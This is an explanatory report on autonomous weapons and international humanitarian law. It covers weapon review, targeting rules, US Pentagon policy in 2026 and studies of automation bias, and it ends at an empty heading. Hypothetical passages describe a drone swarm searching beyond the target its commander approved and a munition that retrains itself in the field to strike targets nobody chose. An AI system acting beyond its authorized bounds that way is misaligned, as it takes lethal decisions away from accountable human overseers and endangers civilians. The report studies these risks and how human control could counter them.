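# From Tool to Teammate to Combatant: Humans and Autonomous Machines in War

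## Weapons, operators and combatants in the law of war

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are already in service. Rebecca Crootof's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) noted that more than thirty states had air, rocket and missile defenses with a mode that lets them fire on their own under human supervision. As machines take over finding, choosing and attacking targets, the soldier who once aimed and fired becomes a supervisor, a member of a team of humans and machines, or someone who launches the machine and has no further part in what it does.

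Armed forces and their lawyers mostly treat an autonomous machine as a tool, however sophisticated. Some engineers and officers prefer to call it a team member. A few lawyers and philosophers have asked whether it could become something like a combatant. Many critics argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, the worth that makes it wrong to treat a person as a mere thing. These groups disagree about who or what makes the decision when an autonomous weapon kills.

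Most attempts at an answer start from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Its categories predate autonomous machines and leave little room for intermediate cases.

### Persons and things

The law of war classes combatants as persons and weapons as things. *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* (Liu, 2012) observes that weapons, from the arrow to the ballistic missile, have been passive implements that people manipulated directly. Crootof infers from the distinction between persons and things that a weapon is lawful or unlawful in itself, whereas a combatant acts lawfully or unlawfully. States therefore regulate weapons through their design, and combatants through training, orders and the threat of punishment. A machine is a weapon in present law, and whether one could ever count as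 a person is a question for later.

The law of war has few rules on weapon design, and the main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, in full the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. It prohibits states from using weapons that cause unnecessary suffering by their nature, cannot be directed at a specific military target, have effects that cannot be limited as the treaty requires, or are likely to do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Separate treaties ban particular weapons. Crootof considers the ban on permanently blinding lasers perhaps the most successful of these, since there are no recorded violations.

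States apply these rules through legal review. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own reviews, and practice is uneven. Crootof reports that most states do not publicly acknowledge conducting reviews, and critics complain that some reviews are perfunctory or that governments avoid them by presenting a new weapon as a small change to an old one. States also disagree about who has this duty. Crootof holds that it binds every state as customary law, which arises from general state practice. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey, which never joined the Protocol, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that each state reviews weapons only according to its own obligations.

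Review also works better for some weapons than for others. A rifle that passes will behave in much the same way for as long as the army keeps it. A machine whose actions depend on its surroundings needs testing in many surroundings, and one that keeps learning in the field may come to behave differently from the weapon the reviewers approved. Crootof suggests several remedies, including short deployments, regular re-evaluation, and a ban on field learning by the functions that select and attack targets. She adds that each would probably need new rules.

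### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

People can use a lawful weapon unlawfully, so a second body of rules governs attacks. Most of the later argument relies on three of these rules.

The principle of *distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

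*Proportionality* prohibits an attack when the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Because the attacker makes this judgment in advance, courts ask what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. A bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

*Precautions in attack* are the practical steps that make the first two rules workable. Those planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

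A bus shows how distinction, proportionality and precautions fit together. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) mentions a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Distinction permits a commander to destroy the bus only while the army is using it or means to use it again; once it is back on its route, it is a civilian object. If the soldiers are still aboard but the driver has stopped beside a crowded market, the bus is a lawful target, but proportionality requires the commander to weigh the people in the market against the value of stopping those soldiers. Precautions mean checking again before firing, waiting for the open road if possible, and aborting if the soldiers get off.

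Each of those answers can change in minutes, so the ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts of the UN text on autonomous weapons contained such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

All three rules impose duties on people. Additional Protocol I places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That may be the commander who orders a weapon's use, the operator, who launches, steers or supervises it, or both. With a rifle, there is seldom any doubt about who decided. If a machine picks out a truck an hour after launch, someone planned the attack but no one chose that truck as the target.

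### Combatant status

Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains. The forces must answer to a responsible command and have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. An operator who belongs to them is a combatant, whether in a trench or at a screen far from the front. The Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that combatant status exists only in international armed conflicts, which are essentially wars between states. Members of rebel groups do not have this status, but their groups must still obey the rules for civil wars.

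Only combatants have the right to take a direct part in hostilities. In practice, this right protects them after capture. They become prisoners of war, and the enemy may not try them for having fought or for any act that the law of war allows, a rule that Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) describe as long-standing custom. The captor may hold prisoners until active hostilities end, to keep them out of the fighting, and must treat them humanely. In return, combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians. Those who fail to do so when captured can lose prisoner-of-war status and face trial for acts of war, according to the ICRC's legal casebook.

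Combatants have the right to fight, but they may also be attacked at any time, even when asleep or in retreat. Civilians lose their protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. The major exception for combatants is that nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes anyone who is in the enemy's hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is defenseless because of wounds or sickness, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Recognizing such a person requires interpreting a gesture or an injury correctly. The ICRC finds it difficult to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations, both against civilians and against wounded or surrendering soldiers.

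Combatants are also legally responsible for their actions. States must teach their forces the law of war and, because training sometimes fails, must search for and try people suspected of its gravest breaches. A war crime generally requires a willful act, which courts usually take to mean intention or recklessness. Under command responsibility, a commander with effective control over subordinates is also liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish crimes the commander knew about or had reason to know about. Crootof observes that the phrase "prevent or punish" implies that no commander can always stop people who think for themselves. These rules assume that combatants can learn the law and fear punishment.

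### Four grades of weapon

Between the rifle and the soldier there is now a good deal of machinery, and Crootof sorts it into four grades.

An *inert* weapon, such as a stone or even the most advanced rifle, needs a person to operate it at the moment it does harm.

An *automated* weapon can act long after anyone has touched it, but only by responding predictably to a preset trigger. Her example is the simple landmine, which kills with no operator present. In her view it does not select anyone, because it goes off when something sets off the trigger.

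A *semi-autonomous* weapon automates part of targeting, but a person must still either select the target or attack it. Most "fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous because the operator picks the target and the missile then guides itself there.

An *autonomous* weapon does both. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case enemy radar. The people who launch it need not know which radar it will destroy, or whether it will find one.

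A landmine and a Harpy differ less than their labels suggest, since both respond to a signal that somebody specified beforehand. Crootof distinguishes them by how the weapon gets from signal to attack. An autonomous weapon draws conclusions from information it has gathered, within limits that people programmed. This criterion separates a Harpy from a tripwire well enough, but it would be harder to apply to a mine with a good sensor and some software.

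A weapon can also change grade depending on how it is used. The SGR-A1, an armed sentry robot that South Korea has used to watch its border with the North, reportedly has a fully autonomous setting, but South Korea maintains that it runs the robot only together with a human operator.

A second set of terms describes the person's place in the process. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack, as the crew of a remotely flown drone does. A human *on the loop* can only stop an attack that the machine will otherwise carry out. Liu warned in 2012 that the growing independence of remote weapons could reduce supervisors to suspending or aborting attacks. A human *out of the loop* neither approves nor stops attacks after launch. The US Navy's Aegis system, working with the Phalanx gun, can switch between these arrangements. It has a mode, meant for a ship whose operators are incapacitated, in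 which it identifies and engages incoming missiles and aircraft by itself.

The terms "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" only partly match the terms that describe a person's place in the loop. Semi-autonomous weapons keep a person in the loop, and autonomous ones leave the person on it or out of it. But a landmine's owner is also out of the loop, and few people would call a landmine autonomous. The loop terms also describe only what power a person has, not whether they have the time and information to use it.

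### A disputed definition

Part of the trouble with the term "autonomous weapon" is that people picture different things when they hear it. Crootof quotes the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who remarked that some people picture a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun and others the Terminator. A treaty would restrict only the weapons that its definition covers, so a state that owns missile defenses or loitering munitions has good reason to care about the definition's exact wording.

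The verbs used to define an autonomous weapon have changed between drafts. The main negotiations take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has worked on a text for years. The July 2024 draft, reproduced in the campaign group Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a weapon that "can select and engage a target" after activation. During 2025 delegates argued over adding the word "identify", which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists among the most debated issues of the week. Opponents objected that a longer list of functions would narrow the category. A manufacturer might argue, for example, that its weapon identifies nothing and merely matches a sensor reading to a stored profile. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that "identify" nevertheless came back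 in the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), along with a new sub-paragraph meant to meet the objection. The same revision removed a passage defining "lethal".

The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, their Chair read two understandings into the record. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, the group having considered and rejected wording about its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a sentry robot with an autonomous setting would seem to count even if its army never switched the setting on. The second distinguished attacks in which the planners themselves determine a specific group, such as a particular formation they have identified, from attacks in which they give the machine a class of targets and leave it to find members of that class. Only a weapon used to find members of a class is clearly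 inside the definition.

It is unclear how much agreement the text reflects. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the definition is merely descriptive. In November 2026 the convention's member states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The member states gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

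This report defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition follows the wording that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and does not make identifying targets a separate requirement. It covers the Harpy, and the Phalanx in automatic mode, but not remotely flown drones whose crews approve each strike. If Crootof is right about what "select" means, it also excludes landmines.

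## The machine as a tool

On the tool view, a weapon is a tool if it carries out a decision that a person has already made, however distant, delayed or indirect its effect. An artillery shell lands perhaps a minute after the crew fires it and a sea mine may wait for months, but in both cases someone decided beforehand what the weapon should do.

The view that the machine is a tool combines a legal claim with a factual one. The legal claim is that only people have duties in an attack, so only people can fail to meet them. A US defense official gave the usual version in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The factual claim is that some person decided on whatever the weapon hit. One can accept the legal claim and doubt the factual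 one, since the law often holds people responsible for things they did not choose, as it may hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps. A person or machine must find an object, identify it, track it, select it as a target, attack it, and assess the result. Armed forces call this sequence a kill chain. The table shows who or what performs each step for five weapons. The last is a drone that steers itself to the target after jamming has cut its radio link.

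| Step | Rifle | Landmine | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Drone with last-stretch guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Soldier | Nobody; the victim comes to the mine | Radar | Radar seeker | Crew, using video and reconnaissance |
| Identify | Soldier | Nobody; the trigger responds to pressure or contact | Software, from speed and heading | Software, by matching signals to a stored list | Crew |
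| Track | Soldier | Not needed | Radar | Seeker | Pilot, then software once the link fails |
| Select | Soldier | Nobody; the person who laid it chose only the place | Software | Software, within the area and target type people set | Pilot |
| Attack | Soldier | Trigger | Software fires the gun | Munition dives on the radar | Pilot commits the drone; software steers the last stretch |
| Assess | Soldier | Nobody, unless someone returns | Radar and software, then the crew | People with other sensors | People, often with a second drone |

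Machines have long helped to find and track targets, and nobody thinks that a radar set makes its gunners' decisions. The tool view is harder to apply when the machine also selects the target. When Phalanx or a Harpy strikes, no person has singled out the object it hits. Defenders of the tool view answer that people selected the object in advance by describing it.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

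The drone in the last column comes from the war in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) after June 2026, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Most need a great deal of human attention. A single small attack drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

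All of these people depend on the radio link. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Last-stretch guidance partly solves this problem. The pilot marks a target on the video feed while the link still works. Software then compares each new image with the marked one and steers to keep the target centered. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as already routine in Ukraine.

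This drone fits the tool view easily, because the pilot chose the vehicle to attack a few seconds before the link failed. If the tracking software switches to the car next to it, the drone has missed, much as a bullet can miss. The pilot can no longer call off the attack, but the same is true of anyone who has fired an unguided shell.

The same software could take over earlier in the flight. If the link fails before the pilot has marked a target, and the drone searches for a tank by itself, it has become an autonomous weapon. The two flights might look identical from the ground. It is unclear whether Russia has fielded such weapons. Bondar and Mande write at one point that nobody has fielded a drone that can do the whole task by itself, with Russia's V2U coming closest, and at another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

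### The case for the tool view

The tool view is strong because people decide so much before an autonomous weapon acts. The crew of a Harpy chooses the area it will search, when it launches and which kinds of radar it may strike, and its fuel limits how long it can search. When it dives, the only thing the crew has not decided is which of perhaps a few matching radars it will attack.

People often make general decisions like this. A customer who tells a bank to pay every bill from the electricity company has decided to pay the March bill before seeing it. The bank's computer works out the amount and the date, but it would be odd to say the computer made the decision. The example also suggests where this view might be weaker. If the March bill is twenty times the usual amount, the customer may fairly object that the instruction never covered it.

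The machine also has no stake in the outcome. Once an engineer has explained how a radar seeker compares one signal with another, there is little temptation to describe it as deciding. Many officers and lawyers also have a practical reason to see the machine as a tool, since this view stops a commander from blaming it. That is a good reason to want the view to be true, but it does not show that a person made the decision in any given case.

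### Wood's argument

The ethicist Nathan Wood (2026) defends the legal half of the view in detail in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or fighters from people who are surrendering, and that using one therefore violates the principle of distinction. Wood replies that the law has never required weapons to make these distinctions, which rifles, grenades and bombs cannot make either. It requires the people who use weapons to direct their attacks at military targets.

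On this argument, a poor sensor, like a large blast radius, limits when a commander may use a weapon. Some anti-tank weapons, for example, might mistake heavy construction or farm machinery for tanks. Launching one beside a building site could well be unlawful, but launching it where there are only tanks would not be.

Wood also relies on Additional Protocol I, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". On his reading, only agents can act. Machines "execute processes" on behalf of the people who launch them, so the attack belongs to those people even if the machine picks the target an hour after launch.

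Wood's main example is a command center in a city. Five to ten civilians, including cleaners and secretaries, usually work there, and an office building is next door. The center matters enough that proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices, or send a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms very well but weapons only fairly well. The drone will probably mistake some brooms for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols, and the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too, and that the duty to minimize civilian harm would make choosing the bomb illegal.

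An opponent might object that the bomb kills the secretary incidentally, whereas the drone aims at her. Wood responds by asking who has violated the law, and when. The person who launches the drone directs it at a command center, just as the person who drops the bomb does, and the drone cannot violate the law because it is not an agent.

This reply assumes that the building is the target. But a drone that shoots people one at a time is an odd way to attack a building, and its whole advantage is that it targets individuals. If the individuals are the targets, the secretary with the telephone is one of them rather than a bystander. A soldier who shot her by mistake might have an excuse, but unlike the drone's users, that soldier would not have known in advance to expect several such mistakes. Even so, Wood's conclusion is hard to reject. The bomb would kill the secretary too, along with more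 of her colleagues, and a law meant to protect civilians should not favor the weapon that kills more of them.

Wood extends the argument to wounded and surrendering soldiers. Surrender requires a clear signal, such as raised hands or a white flag, and he thinks machines can recognize such signals reliably. Wounds are harder to recognize. An attacker's legal duty depends on the information reasonably available, so an infantryman clearing a trench is held to a higher standard than a pilot strafing it from above. Wood would set the standard for an autonomous weapon by its distance from the fighting and the quality of its sensors. An army could then lower the standard by keeping its people further away. The duty to choose a suitable weapon partly addresses this problem, because it applies before launch, when a person can still ask what the machine will be unable to see.

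All this supports the legal claim better than the factual one. Wood may be right that the machine decides nothing, but that doesn't mean a person decided. When a roof tile falls on a passer-by, nobody has decided that it should. Anyone who claims that an autonomous weapon is a tool in the full sense needs to show that the user's decision covered what the weapon struck.

### The precedent of mines

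Liu observes that weapons until now have been passive implements, which suggests a different objection. If a tool is something a person wields, a machine that acts by itself is not a tool. The usual reply is that mines already act without their user. Wood adds that most navies have had guns like Phalanx for decades, and that his definition of autonomous weapons also covers homing torpedoes, which nobody has proposed to treat as anything but weapons.

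The reply shows that a device can be a tool even when no one is operating it. But mines are an awkward precedent for arguing that the ordinary rules on attacks are sufficient. An antipersonnel mine can kill a child as easily as a soldier, often years after the war, and most states have joined a treaty that bans such mines. Although the law treated mines as weapons, many governments concluded that rules for the people who use them would not protect civilians.

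Because a mine is simple, the person who lays it knows that it will go off under anything heavy enough, and can decide with that in mind. The user of a more complicated machine may know much less about what it will strike.

### A known class and an unknown individual

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy any tank of a certain model within a ten-kilometer square before dusk. When it destroys one, the commander knew the class of target but did not know this particular tank existed.

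On the tool view, the commander decided to destroy the tank, just as the bank's customer decided to pay the March bill. Yet if the commander had given the same order to a human tank crew, most people would say that the crew chose which tank to hit. Defenders of the view have to explain why the order leaves a choice to the crew but not to the machine. The best explanation is probably that a crew can look at a tank that fits the order and decide to leave it alone, perhaps because the men inside have climbed out with their hands up. The machine applies its description and any exceptions somebody thought to include. The commander's decision therefore covers everything that fits the description, including tanks the commander would have spared.

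That matters little where fitting the description settles almost everything, as with a missile closing on a ship. Wood makes a similar point about wars between regular armies, where attacking equipment is largely a matter of recognizing objects. It matters a good deal where the description calls for judgment, because a commander can decide in advance only about things that somebody can describe in advance. In a civil war, someone who acts as a lookout or phones in the position of a mortar target may count as taking a direct part in hostilities, yet may look like anyone else with a phone. Wood suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians until there was conclusive evidence against them. This would let some fighters escape, but it would replace a description that a machine cannot apply with one that it might, such as a person aiming a rifle at friendly troops.

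Descriptions can also go out of date. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks spotted by reconnaissance twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm could search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan writes that this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the search led to violations.

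Under the tool view, the answer is fairly clear but depends on what the commander approved. If the commander foresaw that the tanks might scatter and accepted a strike on any tank in the area, the swarm is carrying out the commander's decision. If the commander approved only an attack on the formation, the search goes beyond that decision, and the swarm should break off or request new instructions.

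### A weapon that keeps learning

A loitering munition might pass its legal review because it reliably identifies one model of air-defense radar. If it then retrains itself in the field on the signals it detects, it could start to attack a civilian radar with a similar signal as well. The commander who launches it would still intend to destroy air-defense radars, but the weapon would be selecting targets by a different rule that nobody chose.

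Wood responds to worries about less predictable AI systems by arguing that predictability is a matter of degree, and that artillery shells scatter too. Designers and commanders can restrict where a system operates and what it carries, and the less predictable it is, the fewer missions it can lawfully be used for. This approach works for a weapon with a known error rate, but less well if the rate has changed since it was last measured. A commander relying on the old figure might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of a wrong strike when the actual chance is one in ten.

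The tool view can still apply in this case, but only as a requirement on how armed forces build and maintain their weapons. Crootof's proposal to ban the functions that select and attack targets from learning in the field would meet this requirement. Retesting might also meet it, if armed forces did it often enough to keep up with the changes.

### How the United States writes the view into policy

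The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It assigns every duty to people. Those who authorize, direct or operate an autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapon's design must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area consistent with their intentions, or else stop or obtain further input from the operator. These design rules come close to making the tool view an engineering requirement.

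The directive sets requirements for autonomous weapons but bans none, as the official in charge of the 2023 update told Breaking Defense (2023). Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must again before the weapons enter service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The exemptions include supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. The directive does not cover mines at all.

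Under the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a weapon that searches for any tank of a given model counts as autonomous and needs senior approval. The directive also requires a new approval when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ "substantially" from those that officials approved. It does not define how much difference is substantial, and the rule works better for updates that engineers release on a known date than for gradual learning. Engineers will probably release such updates often, because the directive requires tests to confirm that AI systems can be reprogrammed quickly with new data.

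Critics have complained most about the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 edition repeated the 2012 phrase about human judgment without clarifying it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Tan, American diplomats explained at the UN in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. The argument has some merit, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot deliberate over each one. But outsiders would struggle to show that anyone has breached a standard that varies with every situation.

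Officials do not always describe the directive accurately either. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This is wrong in the usual sense of that phrase, because the directive expressly covers autonomous weapons and sets out how to get them approved. Tan reads the claim as meaning that the United States does not currently authorize offensive weapons of this kind, and knows of no report to the contrary, but notes that the department has never said so directly.

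### The 2026 revision and the dispute over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), accuses earlier administrations of slowing AI adoption through undue bureaucracy. It repeatedly stresses the chain of command and refers to AI systems as "tools" that must be available when the armed forces need them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026.

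A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite and asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile approved a draft that would put the directive's phrase into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft would require a means for operators to intervene, fail-safe manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target. Such records would let investigators check whether a strike followed from the commander's decision. The draft is also stronger than the directive, which requires designs that *allow* people to exercise judgment, because it would have the department ensure that they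 do. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress.

Software makers have become part of the dispute. An army that regards a machine as its tool will not want the manufacturer to retain control over it. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system on which the armed forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval.

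Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan would keep its basic definitions and have the Pentagon explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, which might settle the case of the scattered tanks. Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, want a larger change. They argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies, while the lethal decision increasingly occurs in the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. They would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any such software that meets the same test.

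Taken literally, their description of the software as making the decision contradicts the tool view. Their proposal does not depend on the software deciding anything. Software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones can do more damage than any one drone, which is reason enough to test it and to make named people answerable for it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganizing itself to use many more of these machines. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each armed service would set up its own component. The command's purpose is largely industrial.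 *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as a response to a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. Creating it requires legislation, but if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate authorities he already has, according to an internal memo of 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners aim to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States. The memo also set 4 December as the date for directing the services to create career fields in robotics,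 which suggests that the planners expect the machines to require many people.

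## What human control requires, and how it fares under pressure

On the tool view, a person has decided on everything an autonomous weapon strikes. This requires *human control*, which means having enough knowledge of the target, time to think about it and power to refuse for the attack to count as one's own decision. Campaigners for a treaty usually speak of "meaningful human control", because a person can press a button before every strike and still control very little.

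### The parts of human control

Human control has four parts. The people who approve an attack must know what the target is and who or what is near it. They need enough time to judge whether the attack is lawful and sensible. They must be able to stop it, which requires a working link to the weapon and a commander who will accept a refusal. They must also be accountable, so that others can later find out who approved the attack and why. Accountability does not itself help people recognize that a building is a school, for example, but people who expect to be questioned later may check more carefully.

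Suppose a screen shows an operator a set of coordinates, the label "command post" and a confidence score. The operator approves forty strikes an hour. The software cannot attack without this approval, and it stores the operator's name with each one. This operator is a human in the loop who can stop every attack and is answerable for all of them, but who has only ninety seconds for each and knows nothing about the buildings beyond what is on the screen.

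An army could defend the arrangement by pointing out that people constantly rely on work they have not checked, as a pharmacist relies on a doctor's diagnosis. Approving the list's entries might be reasonable if the operator had good evidence that the list was nearly always right. But the operator would then have decided only to trust the list, and someone or something else would have decided that this particular building was a command post.

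In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue that people must make every decision that affects human values, with enough time and information to make it. A machine may still carry out a decision that people made earlier, as a guided torpedo does. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognizes the recorded sound of a ship, or an unmanned boat with orders to neutralize any contact it classifies as a threat. They concede that the boundary is unclear and depends on an expert's judgment of how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. Using the boat looks harder to justify, because the mine only checks whether a sound matches a recording closely enough, while classifying a contact as a threat involves guessing what it will do.

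People can exercise control before the moment of attack or during it. Van Diggelen and colleagues call these prior and real-time control, and each has strengths the other lacks. In an example they take from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan, Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and families may be inside. The soldiers can shell the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. A commander who sets a rule for such cases weeks ahead has time to consult a lawyer but cannot know who will be in the building. The soldiers at the scene know more but have perhaps a minute to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues would make as many decisions as possible in advance and keep real-time control for late corrections. That seems sensible, but real-time control requires a link to the weapon and someone free to use it. Armies often want autonomy because the enemy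 is jamming the link, events are moving too fast, or there are more machines than people to steer them.

Control is also spread across many people. One analysis that van Diggelen and colleagues cite divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the strike. An analyst may know what a building is, a commander may have the power to spare it, and an operator may be the only one watching it when the missile launches. Unless the analyst's knowledge reaches one of the other two in time, none of them has human control in the full sense.

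### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both matter because operators now get much of what they know about a target from software.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each round. In most of these rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and respondents could change theirs. The experimenters randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI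 or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right.

Respondents changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 percent for those with the least, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. The rate also varied with performance in practice. Respondents who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

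However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. About half of the advice was correct, and the average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The curve measures how much people rely on AI, and only indirectly whether they rely on it too much. Its far end is also uncertain because few respondents had much background in AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

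In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. The cadets also paid more attention to testing. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it had not.

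Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52 percent, although the statistical model adjusts for this. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot. Still, the result counts against the idea that soldiers will accept whatever a machine tells them.

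The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust. That figure is probably far too high. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as there would be if the count included every easier round with AI advice. In that case, many of the supposed rejections would be trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

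Neither experiment closely resembles the work of a targeting cell in wartime. Respondents did ten rounds rather than hundreds, and nobody was waiting for them to finish. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that also holds in war, better software will make its human reviewers less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

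### The Vincennes and the Patriots

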